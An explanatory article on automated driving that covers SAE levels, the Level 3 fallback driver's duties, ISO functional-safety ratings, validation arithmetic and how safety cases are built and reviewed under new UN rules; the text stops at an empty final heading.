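# Human roles in automated driving: designing and validating the system, and serving as the fallback driver in Level 3 cars

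## What do engineers and fallback drivers each do for an automated car?

An automated car uses hardware and software to steer, set its speed and respond to traffic, but people still have a large part in keeping it safe. Engineers, test staff and assessors decide what the system may do, look for its faults and judge whether it is safe enough, both before the car goes on sale and afterwards. They have months or years to do this, with recorded data to use and colleagues to check their work. In some cars, the person in the driver's seat serves as the fallback driver. That person may stop watching the road while the system drives, but must take the wheel within seconds when the car signals.

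Most of the vocabulary for these roles comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts, wrote the current edition with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. The first edition dates from 2014 and the latest from April 2021. A tenth-anniversary study, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), describes how the standard began as shared terminology for technical work and later grew to recognise the human roles. A new edition may follow, because BSI, the British standards body, lists the ISO version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as "Current, Under Review".

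### The basic terms

SAE's scheme starts from the *dynamic driving task*, the part of driving that happens in real time. The task has six subtasks: steering; accelerating and braking; detecting and recognising objects and events and preparing a response; carrying out that response; planning manoeuvres; and making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals. Choosing a destination or departure time is not part of the task. Watching the road therefore counts as driving, so a system that performs the whole task must also watch the road.

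An *automated driving system* (ADS) is hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify, because it acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role. A system that steers and keeps its distance while a person watches for everything else doesn't qualify either.

At Levels 3 and 4 of SAE's scale, an ADS works only within its *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions its maker designed it for, such as road type, speed, weather, time of day and traffic. An ODD can be narrow. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes systems that until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. The limits can also depend on conditions that change along the road, and the ADS, not the driver, determines when they have changed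 too much. In one of SAE's examples, a motorway feature that needs visible lane markings uses its digital map and the car ahead to cross a short stretch where the markings have faded. If the markings disappear for longer, it signals the driver to take over.

*Fallback* is SAE's name for the response required when the ADS leaves its ODD or a failure stops it from driving reliably. Either a person resumes driving, or the person or the ADS brings the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the failure and the surroundings, the car may stop on the hard shoulder or in its current lane, and on a motorway the shoulder is much safer. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a critique calling the term ambiguous.

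A *takeover request* is the alert a Level 3 ADS issues when the person in the driver's seat, the *fallback driver*, needs to perform the fallback promptly. SAE calls the alert a "request to intervene" and the person a "fallback-ready user".

### Levels 2, 3 and 4

J3016 has six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (an automated driving system that can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could). Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in three ways.

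| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drives? | The system steers and controls speed; the driver does the rest | The ADS | The ADS |
| Who watches the road? | The driver | The ADS | The ADS |
| Who takes over when the system cannot go on? | The driver, immediately | The fallback driver, after a takeover request or an evident vehicle failure | The ADS, which can bring the car to a minimal risk condition without help |

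Level 3 is the only level at which the car monitors the road but a person, who may have been looking elsewhere, must take over when the car cannot handle a situation. At Level 2 the person still monitors the road, and at Level 4 the car no longer needs the person to take over.

If the person in the driver's seat is asleep when a Level 4 motorway feature reaches its exit and alerts them, the ADS performs the fallback and stops the car. The person has not failed in a duty, because they were a passenger. A Level 3 design depends on that person to be the fallback driver, and they can't do that while asleep.

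Some Level 3 cars can stop themselves safely in some circumstances, such as when there is a clear hard shoulder alongside. They are still not Level 4, because a Level 4 ADS must be able to do this whenever necessary. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists clearer language on the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 as the main change in the 2021 edition. The industry still uses "Level 2+" for advanced systems that need constant supervision. The chair of the J3016 committee rejected such labels in an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), saying "There are no in-betweens!"

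Even at Level 4, a driverless car that meets something it cannot resolve may contact a human remote assistant, who gives information or advice but does not drive. In SAE's example, the car stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the ADS to proceed.

A feature's level also reflects what the manufacturer intended. SAE International holds that no practical set of tests could conclusively establish the level, so the manufacturer assigns it from knowledge of the design. Likewise, a "role" in J3016 is what the person is expected to do, not what they actually do, so someone who falls asleep behind the wheel of an engaged Level 3 car is still its fallback driver. "Level 3" therefore means that the design relies on a person being ready, and only measurement can show whether people are.

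### What SAE asks of the fallback driver

SAE illustrates Level 3 with a feature that drives in motorway traffic jams. In the jam, the automated driving system (ADS) performs the entire driving task, and the person in the driver's seat does not have to supervise it. When the car reaches a crash scene, which the ADS cannot handle, the system issues a takeover request. The person takes over all the driving and steers around the scene. The car never reaches a minimal risk condition in this example, because it remains drivable and the trip continues.

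The same kind of feature can also reach its limit when the jam clears and traffic speeds up. If the driver does not respond to the request to take over, the car may use what SAE calls a "failure mitigation strategy" and come to a controlled stop in its lane with the hazard lamps on. This is one form of *automated stop*, a manoeuvre that brings the car to a safer state when nobody takes over. J3016 describes this possibility but, as a set of definitions, imposes no requirements on makers, so any obligation to fit such a function has to come from regulation.

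The fallback driver must be properly qualified and able to operate the car. They must be receptive to takeover requests and to evident vehicle failures that affect the driving. When either occurs, they must respond in a timely manner and decide whether to drive on or stop the car. SAE does not require them to monitor the road or the performance of the ADS.

The fallback driver has to be receptive, which SAE defines as being able to focus attention reliably and appropriately in response to a stimulus. SAE distinguishes this from monitoring by comparing it to a fire alarm, which people notice without having watched it. When a front tyre bursts, a receptive driver feels the car pull hard to one side and steers onto the shoulder. SAE does not expect the driver to notice when the glass drops out of a side mirror, since the loss is not apparent and does not affect how the ADS drives.

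A driver may also have to take over without a takeover request, as with the burst tyre. SAE expects the driver to respond to an evident failure, such as a broken suspension part, whether or not the ADS issues a request. A Level 3 car has to hand back the driving as soon as the driver wants it, because the driver may have felt a fault that the ADS does not monitor. After a request, the ADS can keep driving for "at least several seconds", and SAE says elsewhere that the request should leave sufficient time for an appropriate response. J3016 does not give a figure for either period. After a burst tyre, the driver may have to respond immediately.

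Neither duty covers a *silent failure*, in which the ADS misreads the road without detecting its own error. The ADS issues no request, and the car may give no physical sign that anything is wrong. A Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching and might catch the error. Under J3016, a Level 3 ADS monitors its own driving, so protection against silent failures depends mainly on the people who designed and tested the system.

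### One motorway feature from design to monitoring

The table covers the life cycle of a Level 3 motorway feature. The durations are order-of-magnitude estimates, except in the row on use, which follows J3016.

| Stage | Who acts | Time available | Information | Can a colleague correct them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The maker's engineers and managers | Months to years | Specifications, research, experience with earlier systems | Yes, before any customer uses the feature |
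| Validation | Test engineers, and test drivers on public roads | Months for the programme; seconds for a test driver in an emergency | Results from simulation, test track and road, which staff can study again | Yes for the analysis; hardly in an emergency on the road |
| Approval | Auditors and, where the law provides for it, an approval authority | Weeks to months | The maker's safety case, audit findings, test results | Yes; assessors can consult one another and ask for more evidence |
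| Use | The fallback driver | Several seconds after a request; possibly none after an evident failure | What the driver can see, hear and feel on looking up | No |
| Monitoring after release | The maker's safety staff and the authorities | Days to years | Records from many cars | Yes, and later findings can overturn earlier ones |

New international rules set out much of this slow work. The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They cover Levels 3 to 5 and require an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to a law firm's summary, Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).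 Some countries, such as Canada, must write the rules into domestic regulation before they become binding there.

The manufacturer must provide most of the evidence that the ADS is safe. It needs an audited *safety management system*, a set of organised processes for finding, controlling and monitoring risk over the life of the ADS. It must test the system in simulation, on tracks and in real traffic. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. The manufacturer then assembles a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

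Approval therefore depends largely on judging an argument. Presenting the drafts to the UN forum in March 2026, Japan's representative said they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Assessors can judge wrongly, and two of them may read the same evidence differently, but the UN has set up workshops, the first dated 15 October 2026, in which participants exchange interpretations of the new rules and draft amendments.

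Engineers continue their work after the car is released. Under the new rules, cars must record safety-relevant data, and manufacturers must monitor and report how their systems perform on real roads. An engineer can spend a week examining an incident in which the driver had only four seconds to act, compare it with similar incidents in other cars, and ask a colleague whether the explanation holds.

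Engineers have more time than fallback drivers do, but a design error that slips past review goes into every car with that feature, whereas one driver's late reaction endangers one car and the people around it. Some professionals have to react quickly too, since a test driver in a prototype may have to intervene as suddenly as any customer. SAE International covers the preparation of test drivers separately in *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020).

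Customers who serve as fallback drivers also prepare differently from the remote assistants of driverless fleets. For remote assistants, the industry consortium AVSC (2026) recommends baseline training, an evaluation afterwards, recurrent and remedial courses, and attention to workstation design and well-being. For the fallback driver of a private car, J3016 mentions the owner's manual as one way to learn what the feature can do, what its limits are and how to respond when it fails. Even a driver who has read the manual closely faces the takeover alone, in a situation the maker has largely shaped by choosing the roads and speeds at which the feature works, the form of the alert, and how long the ADS will keep driving after it.

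## What do people decide when they design the system?

The designers of a Level 3 car decide where it may drive itself, how it should drive there, what data its software learns from, which hazards to guard against and when the car should hand the driving back to the human driver.

Three ISO standards cover much of this work. ISO 26262 covers *functional safety*, which concerns harm from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction. For example, a fault might cut off the automated steering and let a car drift out of its lane on a motorway. ISO 21448 covers *safety of the intended functionality*, which includes cases where the car drifts with every part working as built, because low sun keeps its camera from picking up the lane markings. Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) applied the forerunner of ISO 21448 to a generic Level 3 motorway system in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of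 Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*. They explain that it covers sensors and algorithms that produce a wrong picture of the road, as well as misuse that the maker could have foreseen. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for components built with machine learning, such as a network trained to find lane markings in camera images.

### Where the car may drive

Designers choose the operational design domain (ODD) early because the hazard analysis depends on it. Work under ISO 26262 starts with an "item definition", a description of the system under analysis. For an automated car, this must include the road types and map areas where the system will operate, according to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Becker and colleagues also list narrowing the ODD as one remedy for a known weakness. If the camera works poorly in heavy rain, the maker can improve the camera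 or keep the system off in those conditions.

The team can also be wrong about what the car will meet inside the ODD. The appendices to *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), published by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, rate what happens when a lane-keeping system fails in various settings. For interstate motorways, they mark the presence of pedestrians as "N/A". If a car left its path on an interstate at low speed with an inattentive driver, the analysts expected it to hit something solid beside the road and cause light or moderate injuries, so they gave this failure the second-lowest of four safety ratings. They gave the same failure the highest rating on a divided road where people walk, because the car could kill someone.

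People stand on motorways after crashes and at roadworks, and a traffic-jam feature may pass them at low speed. A team that accepts the "N/A" has no reason within this analysis to ask what happens if the car drifts towards a motorist standing beside a broken-down car.

### How it should drive there

A manufacturer has to decide in advance, for all its cars, how to settle the small conflicts between safety, speed and the rules that human drivers settle one at a time (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025, *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*). Some of the answers come from UN guidelines, which offer reference models of a "competent and careful" driver for emergencies such as another car cutting in or the car ahead braking. Engineers can compare their system with these models on measures such as the time gap to the car in front.

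Everybody on the road benefits when a car avoids such a crash, so there is little to argue about in those cases. Suryana and colleagues asked 18 experts about a harder case, in which an automated car taking a commuter to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty. The experts consistently put safety first, but they were flexible about obeying the rule and weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against one another. Twelve of the 18 were academics, and they were saying what they would recommend, not what any maker has programmed. A motorway feature has no cyclists to overtake, but its designers still have to decide, for instance, whether it may cross a solid line to get around a stopped car.

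Design errors can be hard to spot from inside the car. If engineers set the following distance too short for a wet road, every car follows too closely in the rain. A check for faulty components won't detect the error, because no component has failed.

### What it learns from

Machine learning moves some of these choices out of the program code. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as shifting the focus from the implementation to the data and the tools. People choose which roads, seasons and countries to record. They also write the rules annotators follow when labeling each image, and the network learns to reproduce those labels.

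A labelling guide might have categories for cars, lorries and motorcycles but none for an overturned trailer. Some annotators would label the trailer as a lorry and others would leave it as background, so the network would learn to ignore some overturned trailers. Testing may not reveal this if annotators used the same guide for the test images, because the network would score well for repeating their mistake. On the road, the system would then miss some overturned trailers without giving any warning.

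ISO/PAS 8800 addresses this with its own development cycle. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) says the cycle includes checking the quality and coverage of training and test data, and monitoring how the component behaves in use. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources from which engineers should derive safety requirements, including a definition of the inputs the component must handle and any shortcomings found in operation. The older standards still apply to the rest of the car. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes an early step in which the team decides which parts stay under ISO 26262 alone and which need the newer guidance.

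Engineers can also add a monitor that checks the network's output while the car is driving. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes one that tests the output against formal rules and logs every violation, so engineers can improve the network or the rules. Such a monitor may catch a network's errors on an unfamiliar scene, but only if they break a rule that someone has written.

Deciding how good the network has to be is harder. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the team has already turned an acceptable level of risk for the whole car into targets for the network, such as a maximum error rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects that nobody has this breakdown for Level 3 systems. The standard can guide a team towards a target for missed obstacles, but the team still has to justify the number.

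### Which hazards to guard against

*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes the sequence that ISO 26262 prescribes. The team defines the item, identifies its hazards and rates the risk of each. Low-risk hazards need only ordinary quality management. The team writes a safety goal for each of the other hazards and derives all later safety requirements from these goals. If the team misses a hazard, no goal or requirement will address it specifically.

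Teams use structured methods to make such gaps less likely. In *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) analysed a system that keeps a car centred in its lane, along with the underlying steering and brakes. They applied seven prompts to each function, including "loss of function", "less than intended" and "not requested". For driver warnings, they identified hazards such as a chime too soft to notice. They used a second method to look for commands that would be unsafe in particular circumstances, even if every part was working.

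The material that teams start from can have gaps too. In an extract from his guide to functional-safety design, John Lindland links each possible failure to NHTSA's pre-crash scenarios, which group past crashes by what immediately preceded them. These scenarios are a sensible source for the crashes people already have, but they could leave out a kind of crash that only automated cars have.

### How the assumed driver changes the rating

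ISO 26262 rates each hazard on three scales:

- *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death).
- *Exposure* runs from E0 to E4 and describes how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* gives E3 as 1% to 10% of average operating time, which puts E4 above 10%.
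- *Controllability* runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable) and describes how well the people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time.

Together, the three ratings determine the hazard's *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut for finding the level by adding the three numbers. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, means the hazard gets no ASIL.

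Suppose the automated steering suddenly cuts out at motorway speed, while the steering wheel still works. If nobody steers, the car leaves its lane and may hit a solid object, so the severity is S3. Motorway driving is common, so the exposure is E4. These two ratings add up to 7, and the remaining rating, controllability, depends on the driver.

| Driver the designers assume | Controllability | Sum | Required level |
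|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, and can easily steer back | C1, "simply controllable" | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B |
| Attentive, but the correction is harder | C2, "normally controllable" | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C |
| Eyes off the road | C3, "difficult to control or uncontrollable" | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |

The speed, the road and the crash are the same in all three rows. Brewer and colleagues reached the two ends of this range in their own analysis, rating an unexpected loss of automated lane centring at B for an attentive Level 2 driver and at D for Level 3. The ratings differ only because the driver can still steer by hand. A steer-by-wire system has no mechanical link in normal operation. If it loses steering altogether, even an attentive driver can do little, and the team rated that hazard D from the start.

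The ratings depend on more than how bad a crash would be. In NHTSA's tables for Level 3, a drift off an interstate at high speed gets a D, but the same drift at very high speed gets a C, because the analysts gave the very-high-speed situation a lower exposure rating. They then assigned each hazard the worst rating it received in any situation.

Engineers broadly agree on C3 when a car has no driver. EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work* reports that the standard always assigns C3 in that case. Level 3 is less clear because someone is in the driver's seat. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* also expects C3 from Level 3 upwards, but its reasons, such as an occupant's blindness or lack of driver training, apply better to a driverless car than to one with a qualified fallback driver. Brewer and colleagues give a stronger reason, which is that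 a person who has been doing something else may be unable to take control immediately.

They applied the same reasoning to Level 2. The team expected some drivers to stop watching the road when the system worked well, and treated this as foreseeable misuse. They analysed Level 2 twice, once with an attentive driver and once with an inattentive one. With the inattentive driver, the rating for loss of lane centring rose from B to D, the same as at Level 3. They suggested assuming that the driver is not engaged unless the car can reliably check.

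Most of these ratings depend on what the designers assume about the driver. If they assume an attentive driver, the steering needs to meet only ASIL B, and the system can switch off when it fails. They may have to add hardware that keeps the car steering after a fault if they assume the driver is reading. The assumption is therefore a design decision, like the choice of a sensor. Because the extra hardware costs money, the maker has a reason to be optimistic about the driver's attention, and the designers are not the ones in the car if the driver looks up too late.

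The assumption can also come from a supplier. Brewer and colleagues rated the sudden loss of power assistance in ordinary electric steering at B, on the assumption that an alert driver can still turn the wheels by hand, with more effort. In an automated car, the automated driving system (ADS) may use the same electric motor to turn the wheels. If the motor fails, nobody is steering until the driver reacts. The team warned carmakers to check whether a single fault in an underlying system could prevent the automation that depends on it from meeting its safety goals. Many steering and braking systems then on the road predated ISO 26262. The 2018 edition of that standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, exempts systems that were already in production or under development when it appeared.

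### When the car asks for help

Designers also decide what the car does when it can no longer drive normally. Brewer and colleagues accepted a system that switches off at once when the driver is attentive, but not at Level 3. A Level 3 system could restrict where it operates, or warn the driver and disengage after a set period. Otherwise it could make an automated stop, at the roadside if it can still steer there. They considered even a stop in the lane preferable to driving on at full speed without working lane control.

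The car must be able to keep driving during the warning period despite the fault that caused the warning. One solution uses three controllers that compare their outputs. If one controller's output differs from the other two, the system blocks that controller and continues with the remaining pair. The steering motor and power supply also need backups, because the controllers can't steer the car without them.

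The designers must then choose the *time budget*, the time between the takeover request and the moment when the driver must be in control. In 2018 Brewer and colleagues wrote that nobody had determined the minimum warning time for lane-centring systems. Aviation used around 20 seconds, which they thought might be more than the systems of the day could provide. A longer time budget requires the ADS to predict earlier that it will reach its limits, which it cannot do for a sudden fault.

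NHTSA's analysts counted a warning as a hazard if it was late, too faint, missing or given when nothing was wrong, but not if it came earlier than necessary. Designers therefore have to decide how much doubt should make the car ask for help. If it asks at the slightest doubt, drivers face needless handovers and may stop taking the requests seriously, but a threshold set too high leaves them little time to respond.

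The design makes two different assumptions about the Level 3 driver. For a sudden failure, the C3 rating assumes that the driver cannot help, which is cautious and leads to stronger hardware. For a takeover request, the design assumes that the same person will be driving competently within seconds. This is more optimistic, and improving hardware such as the steering motor does not make it true. Brewer and colleagues listed "improper transition of control" as a separate hazard, including cases where the driver gets too little time, and rated it D at Level 3.

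### How makers test their assumptions about drivers

A maker can in principle measure controllability. Electronic Design quotes the standard's description of C2 as a hazard that at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid. If 29 randomly chosen drivers face the failure and all 29 avoid harm, the maker can be 95% confident that at least 90% of drivers would. If one of them crashes, the maker needs 45 successes out of 46 for the same confidence. Random selection is the difficult part, because volunteers in a trial know that someone is watching them and may expect something to happen.

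ISO 26262 allows builders to do less, because the 90% figure comes from an annex that, as Electronic Design points out, is informative and not prescriptive. Much therefore depends on the builder's discretion, and two competent teams could give the same hazard different controllability ratings and both claim to have followed the standard.

The US study shows that a careful team can still leave the driver untested. Brewer and colleagues proposed tests in which engineers deliberately introduce faults and watch how the electronics respond, but they left the driver's response to "a separate human factors study". They based their ratings on analysts' judgement and earlier research, which estimated that a disengaged driver needs anywhere from 0.7 seconds to begin steering after an alert to about 10 seconds to refocus on the road. Those estimates measure different things, and a designer could defend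 very different time budgets by choosing between them.

ISO 21448 includes the driver more explicitly in the analysis. Becker and colleagues studied a Level 3 motorway system and looked for events involving the driver, as well as the cameras, radar and maps, that could cause a hazard. They considered whether the driver notices a takeover request, judges the situation correctly and takes the right action, and they suggested design changes to help with takeovers and prevent misuse. They analysed a generic system on paper, so their study identifies what a maker should test but doesn't show how real drivers would perform.

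A newer proposal, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), would rely less on the driver. It argues that the controllability classes assume an attentive driver and so cannot apply directly at Levels 4 and 5. It would instead rate the system's own ability to fall back to a safe state and how well other road users can predict what the car will do. For a Level 3 car, engineers could test the system's fallback without recruiting drivers, but they would still have to find out whether the person in the seat can take over.

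Makers can also fit a camera or sensor to check that the driver is available, instead of assuming it. Brewer and colleagues noted that such a monitor would need its own safety assessment, and railway experience supports this. Many locomotives have a device that cuts the power and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond to a prompt, typically within 30 seconds. These devices have greatly reduced crashes caused by sleeping drivers, but some drivers learn to reset them by habit while lightly asleep.

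Crashes after release could reveal a wrong assumption, but only if someone records the right details. NHTSA's analysts found that the two national crash databases had no code for crashes that a lane-keeping or lane-centring failure might have caused, so the evidence they had from the road was 12 complaints from owners. Most of the owners who gave a cause blamed a software error, though the analysts cautioned that owners may not know how the system works.

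## How do people judge that the system is safe enough?

Developers test automated cars by driving them for a long time and counting the crashes. However, fatal crashes are so rare that a test fleet cannot show before release whether the car will kill fewer people than human drivers do. Developers therefore add evidence from simulation, test tracks and analysis, and use all of it to argue to assessors that the car is safe enough.

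### Why test driving alone cannot prove safety

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far fully automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Their benchmark was American drivers' 2013 record of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Call the chance of a death in any one mile F. The chance of driving a mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. A fleet no safer than human drivers could still finish a test without a death by luck. For 95% confidence, the test has to be so long that such a fleet would have only a 5% chance of finishing it without a death:

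(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

The top of the fraction is about −3.0. When F is tiny, the bottom is almost exactly −F, so n is about 3.0 / F. If F is 1.09 per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This best case assumes that nobody dies. If one person dies during the test, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that the rate is below a limit. That measurement would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would occur over 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars.

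Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a system's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. But a low injury rate does not guarantee a low death rate. A car might almost never hit anything in slow traffic, yet once in many million miles fail to detect a stopped lorry at motorway speed.

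A Level 3 motorway feature should be compared with people driving on motorways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, so the test would be longer. If the motorway rate were half the overall rate, the maker would need 550 million miles without a death.

The test miles also have to resemble the miles that customers will drive. On a mailing list for safety engineers, one member calculated that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could show within a year that they crash no more often than human drivers. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, replied that this holds only if the cars meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and meet them as often. For example, a million miles in dry weather would be little evidence of how safely the cars drive in a wet winter.

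A later message on the same list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describes a method that starts with the confidence the design work has already justified and calculates how much crash-free driving adds to it. Its author finds this more realistic than assuming complete ignorance, because nobody would develop a car without taking precautions. Strong claims are still hard to prove with this method, and the result depends heavily on how much confidence the maker could justify before the driving began.

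At least one fleet has since driven far enough to support conclusions about injuries. *Automated vehicles* (UK Department for Transport, 2026) cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. Over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, Waymo reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. At the overall US rate, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths over that distance, too few to compare death rates. The taxis were also already carrying passengers without a driver when they drove those miles, so the results could not have informed the decision to launch the service.

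### What simulation, tracks and roads can each show

In simulation, engineers can repeat a dangerous situation as often as they like without hurting anyone. To test how a motorway feature responds when another car cuts in, they might vary six things: both cars' speeds, the gap between them, how sharply the other car moves across, the grip of the road and the light. With ten values for each, a computer could run a million different cut-ins.

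Simulation results are only as reliable as the model that produces them. If the simulated camera detects objects through spray better than the real one does, the car will pass tests in simulation that it would fail in the rain. Engineers can check for this by staging some of the simulated cut-ins on a track and comparing the results. A close match is evidence that the simulation is accurate for similar manoeuvres, but it is weaker evidence for a full-speed pile-up, which nobody can stage safely.

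Regulators are still working out how much to trust simulation. The UN forum held a workshop on using virtual tests in place of physical ones across its vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, participants left several issues open, including what qualifications assessors need, how to grade a simulation's credibility, and how much safety margin to add for its uncertainties.

Engineers also have to write the rules for scoring a test. A single run can show whether the car broke a rule it must always follow, such as stopping for a closed lane. Other rules limit how often something happens, such as braking so hard that the driver behind has trouble stopping. One hard stop is little evidence of a problem, so engineers need many runs of similar situations and a limit on how many may end that way. Software has to do most of this scoring because people could not review a million runs, so a mistake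 in a scoring rule can affect every result.

Track tests use the real car, including its tyres, brakes and sensors, and engineers can repeat them with soft dummies in place of people and other vehicles. The tests are slow to set up, so a maker can run only a small share of the situations it simulates. Engineers also choose each situation beforehand, so a track test is unlikely to reveal a hazard they have not thought of.

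Road tests can reveal such hazards. A prototype may come across a mattress in the fast lane or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and the team can then add the scene to its simulations. Trained test drivers are ready to intervene, and when one does, engineers work out what the car would have done otherwise. However, the team cannot produce a rare event on demand on a public road or repeat one exactly.

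All these methods depend on the team's list of situations to test. A car that passes all 500 scenarios on a list may still fail in one that is missing from it, such as the previous section's example of a motorist standing beside a broken-down car. Engineers can estimate how complete the list is by counting how often road tests encounter a new kind of situation. If the last 100,000 miles brought none, Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic gives 95% confidence that new kinds appear less than once in about 33,000 miles, a distance that a large fleet of customers' cars could cover in minutes.

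### A safety case for one motorway feature

The maker has to combine all this evidence into a safety case. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering company that studied automated-vehicle assurance for the UK government, says the report to the regulator should define the vehicle and how it will operate, and include the safety analysis, the test results and evidence about the maker's safety management system. The report also needs a structured argument that these items together are complete enough to support the maker's claims.

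A safety case therefore contains claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Suppose a maker claims that its feature, on approved motorways at up to 95 km/h, does not expose people to unreasonable risk when other vehicles cut in. The table breaks this claim into four smaller ones.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What a reviewer might question |
|---|---|---|
| The car notices a vehicle entering its lane early enough | Track tests with a dummy vehicle; labelled recordings from the road | Do the recordings include motorcycles, spray and low sun? |
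| The car avoids every crash that a competent and careful driver would avoid | A million simulated cut-ins, with a sample repeated on the track | Does the simulated wet road match a real one? How good is the imagined driver? |
| Cut-ins too sudden for the car to avoid are rare | Counts from recorded traffic | Are those roads typical of the ones customers will use? |
| The maker will find out if any of this is wrong | A plan for monitoring cars after release | Will staff see near misses as well as crashes? |

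The argument is that a car that notices cut-ins and responds well will crash only in the most sudden ones, which are rare enough to accept. The maker can estimate how often such crashes will happen. If recordings show one dangerous cut-in every 10,000 miles, and the car crashes in one of every 1,000 in simulation, it will have such a crash about once every 10 million miles. American drivers have 190 reported crashes of all kinds per 100 million miles, or roughly one every 530,000 miles. The car's crashes after cut-ins would then occur at about a twentieth of the human rate for all crashes.

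Both inputs could be wrong. If the recordings came from quiet roads and customers meet dangerous cut-ins five times as often, the estimate becomes one crash in 2 million miles. Better data could correct the estimate, but people would still have to judge whether one crash in 10 million miles is acceptable. That depends on how badly the crashes injure people, what else could go wrong with the car, and how much risk the public should bear for a feature that lets the driver look away from the road.

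The safety team decides when it has tested enough scenarios, and managers decide when the remaining doubts no longer justify a delay. A team that has spent years on a feature may look harder for evidence that it is safe than for evidence that it isn't. This is the main reason to have someone outside the team review the safety case.

### Who reviews the case?

UL, an American organisation that writes safety standards, published UL 4600, a standard for such safety cases, in 2020. It covers automated products that operate without human supervision, including cars. The standard lists the topics that the safety case has to address, gives many examples of hazards and mistakes to consider, and calls for an independent assessment. It does not set a maximum crash rate or a fixed series of tests.

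The lists can help a team notice something it has overlooked. An engineer who reads a prompt about unusual objects on the road, for example, may think of overturned trailers for the first time. Under UL 4600, people judge whether the maker's answer is good enough, so two cars could both conform to the standard and have different crash rates.

The draft UN rules of January 2026 also called for an independent review of the safety case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, pointed out in a letter to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that the draft did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company, what qualifications the reviewer needed, or who would be responsible if the reviewer accepted a case and a safety problem emerged later.

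The industry group wants to allow internal reviewers, as ISO 26262 does, if they are organisationally separate from the team whose work they review. Internal reviewers know the technology and can see confidential designs. Requiring outsiders could delay releases if too few qualified people were available. However, an outsider may be freer to object than someone who works for the company that wants to sell the car, although an outsider chosen and paid by the maker also has a reason to keep the client happy.

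The group also worries that safety analyses could be used as admissions in court, and it asks for protection against this in its letter. In the United States, people who sue a carmaker can obtain many of its internal records. A useful safety case records the team's doubts as well as its successes, but engineers who expect a hostile lawyer to read it may write down fewer doubts, leaving the reviewer with less information.

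### What the UN rules require, and when

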